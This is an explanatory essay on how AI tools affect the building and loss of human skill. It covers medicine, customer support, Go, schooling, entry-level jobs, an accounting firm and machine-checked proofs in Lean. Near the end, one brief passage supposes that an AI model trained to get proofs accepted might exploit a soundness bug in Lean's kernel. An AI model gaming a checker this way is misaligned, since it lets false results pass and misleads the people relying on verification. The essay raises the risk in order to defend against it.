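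Radiology has even less evidence on never-skilling. The inexperienced readers in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions most often, but they would presumably also have done worse than their seniors without the software. To tell never-skilling from ordinary inexperience, researchers would need to have residents who learned to read scans with AI and residents who learned without it read the same scans unaided, a comparison like that of Orzeszko and colleagues.

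### Looking before the software answers

One possible safeguard is to have doctors decide before they see the AI's findings. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings straight away, and others first had to record a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

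A German screening programme found a better compromise. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 on 463,094 women whose mammograms 119 radiologists had read at 12 sites. The software labelled examinations that it rated as clearly normal. For the rest, it showed no rating until the radiologist had finished. If the radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again and marked the suspicious area.

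The alert appeared in 3,959 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them and kept their first judgment in the other 2,882, so they usually did not defer to the software. Doctors later diagnosed breast cancer in 204 of these women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They chose whether to use it for each examination, so the groups were not random, although the researchers adjusted for this.

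The design keeps the radiologist practising on the difficult images and brings in the machine only where an independent opinion is most useful. It does not protect against the other kind of error, in which the machine wrongly labels an image normal. The radiologist receives the image with that label already on it and, with hundreds of images to get through, has every reason to spend less time on it.

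This is hard to do in colonoscopy. A mammogram stays on the screen, but the view inside the bowel changes as the doctor withdraws the camera, and a second pass with the software on would lengthen every examination. The usual proposal is therefore to set aside time for doctors to work without the software. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular AI-off practice and separate records of how doctors perform with and without the software. Levartovsky and Kopylov want AI-off sessions for trainees.

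None of them cites a trial of this, but two of the studies come close to one. The Polish doctors had the software off for nearly half of their examinations after it arrived, and their detection rate was lower on those examinations. The Japanese doctors also spent about half their time without it and did not decline. If the Polish loss was real, switching the software off now and then is not enough to prevent it, and a hospital that adopts AI-off days would still have to check the results of those days.

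## Customer support and Go: AI that passes on expert skill

The experienced endoscopists could already find polyps without the software, so they had little to learn from it. Software can do more for people who are not yet good at a job, and the best evidence comes from a help desk.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large business software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small firms in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. By industry estimates, 60 percent of such agents leave each year, so help desks always have many beginners.

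### Learning from the best agents' chats

The best agents ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. They also know how to calm an angry customer, though few could say exactly how. Managers tried to pass on these habits in weekly meetings with each agent, but they had time to review only a few chats and often just told the agent that some number was too low.

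The AI assistant learned these habits from examples. Its developers started with one of OpenAI's GPT language models and trained it further on a large collection of customer chats. Each chat was labeled with its outcome, including how long it took and whether the agent solved the problem. The labels also showed whether the company rated the agent a top performer. The model could pick up the wording and order of questions typical of successful chats. During a new chat, it suggests replies and links to technical documents, which are visible only to the agent. The agent can send, edit or ignore them. Agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average.

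The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because it had limited licences and only two people to run training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, and each agent with their own earlier record. Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36 percent and the most skilled fifth gained nothing. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Managers decided who got it first, which could have distorted the comparison, but a small pilot with randomly chosen users gave similar results.

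The assistant helped agents most with the problems they had met least often, shortening those chats by 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for the most familiar problems. Less skilled agents also began to write more like the best ones. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the similarity between the two groups' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a fair-sized change, because a top agent's own chats from before and after the assistant was introduced scored only 0.67. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because customers' questions may also have changed.

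### When the assistant went down

Outages made it possible to check whether agents had learned from the assistant or had achieved all this just by pasting in its suggestions. The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, once because an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. During outages, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they first had it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

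This gain went to agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months. If ordinary job experience explained the improvement, both groups should have sped up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. For example, an agent who would never have thought to pause and sum up the problem does it because the assistant suggests it, sees that customers like it, and keeps doing it.

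The outage evidence has weaknesses. Outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the customers affected may have had different problems. Chats shortened by 15 to 25 percent during outages, compared with 10 to 15 percent when the assistant was working. Learning alone can't explain why agents would do better without help than with it. The researchers could measure only the length of these chats, and a short chat may leave the problem unsolved. The agents who followed suggestions most closely may also have been keener to learn. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that an AI tool can pass tacit knowledge from some people to others, because nobody had written down what the best agents did, and weaker agents could apparently do some of it with the tool off.

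### Who writes the next good answers

The assistant learned its advice from top performers, but they gained little from it. They solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems after they got it, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Yet, like the other agents, they followed more of its suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that top performers are tempted to use an adequate reply already on the screen rather than make the effort to write a better one. If the best agents stop writing their own replies, later versions of the model will have fewer good examples to learn from, especially for new problems. The study found no decline during the rollout, since agents who started with later versions gained as much in their first month as those who started with earlier versions. But a few months is probably too short for such a decline to appear.

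Pay gives top agents no reason to keep writing their own replies when the assistant offers one. Agents typically earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for their own speed and success rate, so an agent whose chats improved the work of a thousand colleagues would earn nothing extra for it. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres now have their best staff review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones. Paying staff to supply examples seems better than hoping they will go on writing their own replies.

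Old chats also go out of date. This company's products and customers' questions were fairly stable, but when a tax rule changes, somebody has to work out the new answer before any chat can contain it.

A text chat is unusually easy to learn from because the transcript contains everything that passes between the agent and the customer, whereas a film of a breech birth leaves out what the midwife's hands feel. But the transcript doesn't show the diagnoses an agent considered and rejected, and the polite wording may be easier to copy than the thinking behind it.

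A randomised experiment in China fits this suspicion. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied agents at the online retailer Alibaba who handle refunds and late deliveries, often in several chats at once. Agents with an AI assistant finished faster and got higher ratings from customers, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. Weaker agents gained most. For the top fifth, the assistant lowered ratings and led more customers to come back. With the assistant, these agents spent longer away from the customer's chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. A company could reasonably give such a tool to beginners and let its best agents work without it, which would also keep up the supply of new examples.

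### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A game can continue in far too many ways to calculate, so professionals judge many positions by feel. Before strong programs existed, they learned by replaying the best players' tournament games and discussing them with one another, as *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes. Opponents also usually review a game together afterward.

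In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, by four games to one. Very strong programs became publicly available in 2017, and many professionals now study with KataGo, which is free. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successors learned by playing against themselves. They therefore have skill that no human player had before and cannot explain it in words. A professional learns from KataGo much as Polanyi's apprentice learned from the master, by watching, imitating and finding out which moves were mistakes.

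Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how superhuman AI affected human play. They used the Go program KataGo to estimate how far each of 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 fell short of the program's best move. Quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. New moves had previously scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index, but the gap later shrank to 0.09.

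Shin and colleagues checked in several ways whether the players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 60 percent of the moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of games have left every previously recorded sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line, which is harder to prepare for by memorising. But memory certainly plays a part. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of a large collection of professional games, shows that agreement with AI moves grew much more in the first 50 moves than later.

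This study used KataGo to judge players who had learned from a similar program, so a player who had merely picked up the programs' preferences would also score well. That matters less than it would in translation or medicine, since these programs beat every human in an even game. Results of games against a program are a more independent check. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with two extra stones on the board. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *Go Lives*, says a similar program wins about 90 percent of its casual games against professionals with that advantage. In the second game of his match, Shin played a long, complicated corner opening without mistakes because he had memorised the answers from KataGo.

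The conditions favoured him. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. One match by an exceptional player is also weak evidence about other professionals. Their tournament games are better evidence, because players are not allowed to consult a program while playing. Those 5.8 million moves therefore measure unaided skill, which hospitals rarely measure in doctors who work with AI.

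### Strong players changed most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves and found the largest improvement early in the game. Younger players, and those in countries with more exposure to AI, improved more than others. This is evidence that AI caused the improvement, because a change that affected all professionals alike would not produce that pattern.

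The same group then studied joseki, the standard sequences for opening play in a corner. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before 2017 the four most popular sequences made up between 8 and 13 percent of the total. Soon afterwards the top four made up 37 percent, and one that hardly anyone had played before accounted for almost 19 percent alone. The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 67 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 53 percent for the bottom tenth.

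Choi and colleagues attribute this to the programs not giving reasons for their moves. A strong player can work out why a move is good and what to do after it, whereas a weaker one may play the same move and then not know how to continue. At the help desk, an agent could send a good reply without understanding why it worked, and the weakest agents gained most. The Go figures are only indirect evidence about who gained, because a player can adopt a new sequence without playing better. But Lee Sedol reached the same view, saying in a July 2026 lecture that AI had widened the gap because the top players make better use of it, according to the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026).

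Whether AI has made Go more uniform depends on which moves one counts. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,000 games from four centuries, focusing on the first two moves. AI changed these only modestly and briefly. Their variety peaked in the early 1980s, as *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) notes, and then declined as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. That slow merging does not explain well the sudden change in corner sequences within a year or so of the programs' release, so AI may have affected corner play even though it had little effect on the first two moves.

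Later in the game, players have become more adventurous. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how entangled a position is. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network and tested how much adding a stone anywhere on the board would change the prospects of both points in each linked pair. Their measure, the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that one move can affect several of them.

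Since 2016, Go professionals have kept positions more entangled than professionals did from 2000 to 2015. But this rise in entanglement began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point to the first fairly good programs of that period, but more play and study on the internet could also explain it. Human players still make more errors as fights accumulate on the board, a problem the programs in the study largely avoided.

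### What is left for Go teachers

Good figures on Go schools and teachers are hard to find, so the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals practise every day by reproducing KataGo's suggestions, and that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's choices a little over 37 percent of the time. Lee, who learned Go as an art, told MIT Technology Review that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art (quoted on a chess forum by towforce, 2026). The same article reports that even leading players do not understand all of the programs' moves.

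Human teachers still have plenty to do. KataGo can show a beginner that a move lost six points, but a teacher can explain what the beginner was probably trying to do and why it failed. KataGo's point estimates do help, because people also judge a game by counting points. Morse thinks this made KataGo more useful for study than earlier programs, which gave only a probability of winning. A player without a strong study group nearby can now train with a program that is stronger than any group.

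Go players have lost some variety in their openings and perhaps some of their reasons for studying together. But the transmission of skill has not broken down, since there are still many strong players and game records preserve the old openings. Players could still use those openings, though they might lose a few points.

### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

An experiment in a Turkish high school shows that the same technology can have the opposite effect. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice and then took it away. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes, some with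 an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer.

For every ten practice problems that students with textbooks solved, those with the ordinary chatbot solved about 15 and those with the hint-giving version about 23. All of them then took a test without AI. Compared with the textbook group, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower and the hint-giving group scored about the same, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

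Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm, but its students learned no more than those who used textbooks. Practice scores alone would have ranked the hint group far ahead and the textbook group last. The experiment was short and used a model that is now old, so a better tutor might do more, but showing this would require the same kind of test, in which students work without the tutor.

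### Copying, feedback and practice

The support agents who copied most learned most, while students who could copy learned less, probably because of what happened after the copying. An agent who sent a suggested reply still had to read the customer's answer and continue the conversation, perhaps for another half hour, whereas a student who copied the solution had finished the problem. Go players are like the agents, because a memorised opening soon runs out and they have to play the rest of the game alone.

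Feedback was also quick and clear. Customers replied within minutes, and the company recorded whether the problem was solved. A Go player knows the result by the end of the game, and KataGo can then show which moves lost the most points. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so doctors who learn to search from software would also need some other way to learn what they missed.

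Both groups also practised constantly with real customers and real opponents. A beginner can learn from an assistant like this only after getting the job, and a company that needs fewer agents to answer the same number of customers may not hire them.

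## Entry-level work in software, law and finance

New lawyers, bankers and programmers, like support agents, have to learn the work on the job, and much of what they do at first is routine. At an investment bank, juniors fill in financial models and check documents for senior colleagues who know which model suits a deal and which figure looks wrong. By working beside these colleagues, the juniors gradually learn to make these judgments themselves. The firm gets cheap labour in return for training that no course offers.

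Juniors are willing to work very long hours for training. Junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week and under-report their time to get around an 80-hour limit, according to Ide. The consulting firm McKinsey still rejects more than 99 percent of its applicants. Part of the attraction is prestige, but people who start their careers in better places also tend to do better for years afterwards. AI threatens this exchange of labor for training because it can do more and more of the routine work that juniors offer.

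### Why trainees cannot borrow instead

A 25-year-old who will earn a lot at 40 could in principle borrow money to pay a leading lawyer for training and repay the loan later. Ide gives two reasons why lenders do not offer such loans. Tacit skill is hard to verify, so a bank cannot check whether the lawyer passed it on. The skill is also part of the borrower, so the bank cannot repossess it as it could a house if the borrower stops paying.

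A law firm that trains a junior in exchange for a share of the junior's later earnings has the same problem, because it cannot enforce a claim on what the junior earns elsewhere. American students do borrow for law school, but mostly from the government, which lends without collateral, and the school certifies what they learned. The trainees in Ide's model also have no savings, so they cannot pay in advance, as the parents of many London apprentices did. They can pay only by working for a lower wage, which cannot fall below zero.

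### Ide's model of who learns from whom

In Ide's model, revised in June 2026, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert's project consists of N units of routine tasks, and machines do I of them. Each novice does one unit, so the project needs N − I novices. Each novice ends up with the same skill as their mentor.

There are as many novices as experts. If every active expert needs four novices, only a quarter of the experts can have any, and since novices compete for the best mentors, the top quarter trains the entire next generation. How much better that generation is depends on how far the top quarter is ahead of the rest. In the main case, skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else:

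share of experts with skill above q = (x / q)^α

Here x is the skill of the least skilled expert, and a smaller α, called the tail index, means that the best are further ahead. If α is 2, a quarter of the experts have at least twice the minimum skill, because (1/2)² = 1/4. Since the next generation learns only from them, its minimum is twice as high. The same thing happens in every generation, so skill grows by a constant factor:

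growth factor per generation = (N − I)^(1/α)

With four novices per expert and α = 2, skill grows by a factor of √4 = 2 each generation. If new software takes over the work of one of the four novices, the factor falls to √3, or about 1.73. After five generations, skill is then about 16 times its starting level instead of 32 times.

Nobody has lost a job, but the top quarter of experts now train only three-quarters of the novices. The rest learn from experts ranked just below, who previously had no work for them. Output rises at first because the software is better than the novice it replaces and more experts are active. But a quarter of the novices now learn from weaker mentors and will pass on what they learned.

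The initial gain can hide the loss for a long time. In Ide's model, if the software is 10 percent better than a novice at the work it takes over, output immediately rises 27 percent, but by the second generation it is lower than it would have been without the software. If the software is twice as good as a novice, this drop comes in the sixth generation. Ide's illustration discounts the future as if a generation lasted ten years, which would put the drops 20 and 60 years away.

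The best experts have no reason to prevent this. Novices would pay more to keep their places, but they already work for the minimum and have nothing else to offer. So the experts compare the software only with the work a novice does now, and ignore what that novice would later have taught others. Ide shows that this can leave society worse off overall if people care enough about later generations.

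The result reverses if the software lets each expert take on enough extra work. An expert who needs three novices per project instead of four, but can now supervise twice as many projects, has six novices. The growth factor is √6, or about 2.45, which is higher than before the software arrived. Supervising a third more projects would be enough to break even. Ide expects experts to fall short of this if the software is only slightly better than a novice, since it saves little supervision time. They will also fall short if the slowest tasks, which novices still do, determine how long a project takes to supervise.

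New technology can also create junior work. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts new tasks, such as standardising data and auditing formulas. Automating work that taught novices nothing does not harm their training.

The model is deliberately simple. Real novices do not copy their mentors perfectly, and the most skilled partner in a law firm may be a poor teacher. In the model, growth continues forever only because there is always someone further ahead to learn from, which Ide treats as shorthand for a supply of undiscovered ideas. The main model also leaves out the possibility that AI itself teaches skills, as it apparently did for support agents.

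Some evidence suggests that a first job has lasting effects. Ide cites Oyer, who found that economists who finished their training in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years. Arellano-Bover found that people in Spain whose first employer was larger went on to earn more. But nobody has yet tracked whether AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors. The only evidence is anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

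### Garicano and Rayo's threshold

Ide asks which seniors will train the juniors. In *Training in the Age of AI*, the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo ask whether training a junior will still be worthwhile for a senior. They define an "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number, e (about 2.718), careers are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below e, training becomes shorter, the senior has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI could make the career collapse.

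A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works for nothing for T years and then keeps everything they earn. The trainee can leave at any moment and earn what their current skill is worth, so a senior who teaches everything in the first month will lose the trainee in the second. The prospect of finishing becomes more valuable as it gets closer, and the senior can let the trainee's skill rise at the same rate, which is the interest rate r. A trainee who will eventually produce 1 a year therefore starts at e^(−rT). The senior's earnings from the whole training, valued at its start, are

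T × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the senior more years of free work, but the trainee starts with less skill. The best length for the senior is 1/r years, where r is the interest rate, or ten years at a rate of 10 percent. The trainee then starts out producing 1/e, or about 37 percent, of a graduate's output.

If AI cannot yet match someone with 37 percent of the full skill, the trainee is useful from the first day and the training does not change. If AI matches someone at 50 percent, a trainee below that level has no useful work to offer, so the senior has to teach the first half of the skill for nothing in return. The trainee then works in exchange for the rest of the training, which takes about seven years. If AI matches someone at 90 percent, that exchange lasts about one year, and few seniors would take on a trainee.

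AI can also raise the ratio by making fully trained people more productive. A career therefore stays viable if AI improves its experts' work as fast as it catches up with its novices. This is hard to measure for any real profession, because the skill a novice needs to outperform AI changes with every new model.

### Jobs for workers aged 22 to 25

Both models assume that AI reduces the demand for junior work. The best-known evidence for this comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on or speed up.

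Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

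Young workers' employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use the AI model Claude to do tasks for them, and did not occur in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge, as judged by the work experience and on-the-job training those occupations require.

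Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and there are several other possible explanations. Interest rates seem unlikely to explain much of it, although they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and could have led firms to stop hiring. When the researchers allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at 18 percentage points. It also kept widening after rates started to fall.

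Remote work is a stronger candidate explanation, because juniors are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. In the payroll data, accounting for it only shrinks the gap to 15 points. The results seem to differ mainly because the two teams used different data, and it isn't clear which data are better for this purpose.

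Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and then lost ground, so part of their decline started before ChatGPT existed. By late 2022 they were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position, but they kept falling for more than three years after that.

Adjusting for education changes the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved to 9 points and was only borderline significant. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021, it fell to 6 points and was not significant. They reply that this comparison may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. But the same numbers would appear if the pandemic had left graduates less well prepared, or if employers had lost interest in new graduates for some other reason.

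ADP's clients also differ from the economy as a whole. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data for the same years. But the two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which include law firms, software companies and banks, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. Young people have clearly had a harder time getting into such work, and AI is probably part of the reason, but it could account for anywhere from a small part to most of the gap.

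Payroll records also cannot show what the juniors who were hired are learning.

### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this directly with 52 programmers as part of a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

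The group with AI scored 50 percent on average and the group without it 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, slightly less than the 17 between those averages. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four people without it did not.

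The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Losing this skill matters because programmers who let AI write code still have to notice when it is wrong.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

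| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
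| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the last three rows did about as well as those who had no AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. The study of Turkish students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers is better evidence that how people use AI matters, because the researchers decided which chatbot each class got.

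The trial is a weak guide to whole careers. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They worked with the new library for about half an hour, for a fixed fee and under instructions to finish as fast as possible, and nobody tested them again a month later. The trial shows that a person can finish a task with AI and learn less from it than someone who had to struggle. It does not prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a conclusion some readers drew and Goedecke questioned in the blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?* Current assistants can do much more of the work on their own, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be larger with them.

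In preliminary experiments with participants from the first recruitment platform, 35 percent of those told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. A firm that tells its trainees to practise without AI will probably have the same problem.

### Accountants without their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines an accounting firm in northern Europe that lost a tool its staff had relied on for years. The study draws on interviews with 13 of the firm's staff, several more than once, and with people from the software supplier and the national accounting association.

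Some of the firm's accountants tracked clients' buildings, vehicles and machines, which lose value every year. A company may record this loss differently in its accounts and on its tax return, and someone has to track the difference over many years. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learned mostly by doing the work. In 2008 the firm bought a program that did nearly all of it and produced a finished tax form.

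The program worked extremely well. The accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for them. When the agency had a question, one accountant copied the answer the program suggested. The firm's precautions included a program that could explain its calculations and internal sessions where one accountant passed on what they had learned in outside training. But hardly anyone used the explanations, and another accountant recalled tuning out during the sessions because the program already took care of everything.

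In 2015 managers replaced the firm's accounting systems with a single one to simplify its IT. The old program had recorded differences between the accounts and the tax returns, but the new system did not, and the accountant who had gone to the training left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not add up, because nobody had recorded the differences. One accountant said, "We kind of didn't even know" that the old program did this. The firm had to bring in that program's supplier to correct the figures.

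One colleague, with 15 years at the firm, had once done the work by hand, so this was deskilling. Two others had joined around the time the program arrived and had learned only the standard cases, so for them it was closer to never-skilling. The unit's manager could do the work herself, and was surprised when she asked where a number came from and was told it came from the report.

The errors began after the program was gone, and the program itself had not made a mistake. The tax agency and the clients noticed the errors because neither depended on the firm's software. If the program had gone wrong while the accountants still trusted it, the agency and the clients would probably have found out first.

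Regaining the skill took a lot of work. The accountants used old client files and spreadsheets to work out how the program had calculated its figures, read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. Managers made outside training compulsory this time, ran workshops on example cases, and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 skills were clearly improving. The firm then automated some of the repetitive steps again, but expected each team to know how to do the work itself.

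The recovery was easier than many others because the rules, the old files and people who knew the work were still available. The evidence comes from interviews at a single firm, and nobody tested the accountants before, during or after. But companies rarely let researchers watch such a failure, so similar cases may be more common than the published record suggests.

### What firms have tried

The accounting firm's first precautions failed because they were optional. Compulsory training worked better, but it came after the tax agency's questions had made the problem obvious, so people had a strong reason to pay attention. It is unclear whether compulsory sessions would have preserved the skill while the program was still doing everything.

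There is better evidence for seating juniors near experienced colleagues. Emanuel and colleagues, whose study Ide summarises, used office closures and a later return to the office at a large American company to compare software engineers who sat near their colleagues with engineers who did not. Younger engineers got more feedback when they shared an office with experienced ones, and later wrote better code. Sharing an office lets seniors see juniors' work again, but it helps only juniors who have a job.

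Another option is to test people without AI before promoting or hiring them. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among newer users who reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a major university team contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards these patterns tended to do better without AI.

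Yao argues that the qualifying rounds screened out people who let AI do their practice and let through those who used it to practise better. That is plausible, although a programmer who was simply improving would also solve problems at the first attempt. Even if Yao is right, such a test only identifies people who have learned the skill, and an employer who uses one still needs somewhere for the others to learn.

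Ide suggests that governments could subsidise junior posts with good mentors, support training like medical residencies, or tax or limit some uses of software that replaces entry-level work. These proposals have no measured results, and a tax on such software would be hard to design because the same program may replace one junior and help another. The case for subsidies is stronger because the young engineers who had learned beside experienced colleagues were also more likely to be hired away to better jobs. The company that trained them therefore paid for skills that benefited its competitors.

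## Mathematics: machine-checked proofs and human understanding

The accounting firm learned that its figures were wrong because outsiders noticed. In mathematics, a person or an AI model can write a proof in a form that software checks for errors step by step. Unlike the AI model, this software did not learn from examples, so it has no tendency to repeat the model's mistakes. None of the earlier cases had an independent check this good. Mathematicians still disagree about whether passing it is enough when nobody has understood the proof.

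### What Lean checks

Experts can need months or years to check a long proof by hand. In 2013 the number theorist Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had problems. Helfgott believed he had fixed them, but the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it in November 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics.

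Such checks need a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a strict formal language. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which dates from 2013, and share a large library of checked results called Mathlib. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result their work relies on.

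Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an even number is even. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k, so the proof has to supply a whole number m with n² = 2m. It can use m = 2k². For example, when n is 6, k is 3 and m is 18. The kernel confirms, using rules of arithmetic it has already checked, that (2k)² equals 2 × 2k². It would reject the proof if m were k² instead.

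The kernel checks the proof the same way whether a professor, a student or an AI model thought of 2k². In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that Lean suits AI for this reason, since people need to trust only the small kernel and the proofs can come from anywhere.

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In 2026 Lean's developers had to deal with a soundness bug, the kind that could let through a proof of a false statement. An AI model trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit such a bug. One protection is to export a proof and run it through a separate checker, as Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura points out in his talk *Lean* (2026).

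### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A mistake in the statement the kernel is asked to check is a bigger worry than a fault in the kernel itself. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example on Xena, a blog run by Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

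Lean accepts that code because it only defines a statement. The mistake would show up when someone tried to prove the statement and failed. A true statement that isn't the intended one is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally written "n = 4" in place of "n is 3 or more", the statement would cover only a case that Fermat himself proved, and the kernel would accept a proof of it without indicating that the rest of the theorem was missing.

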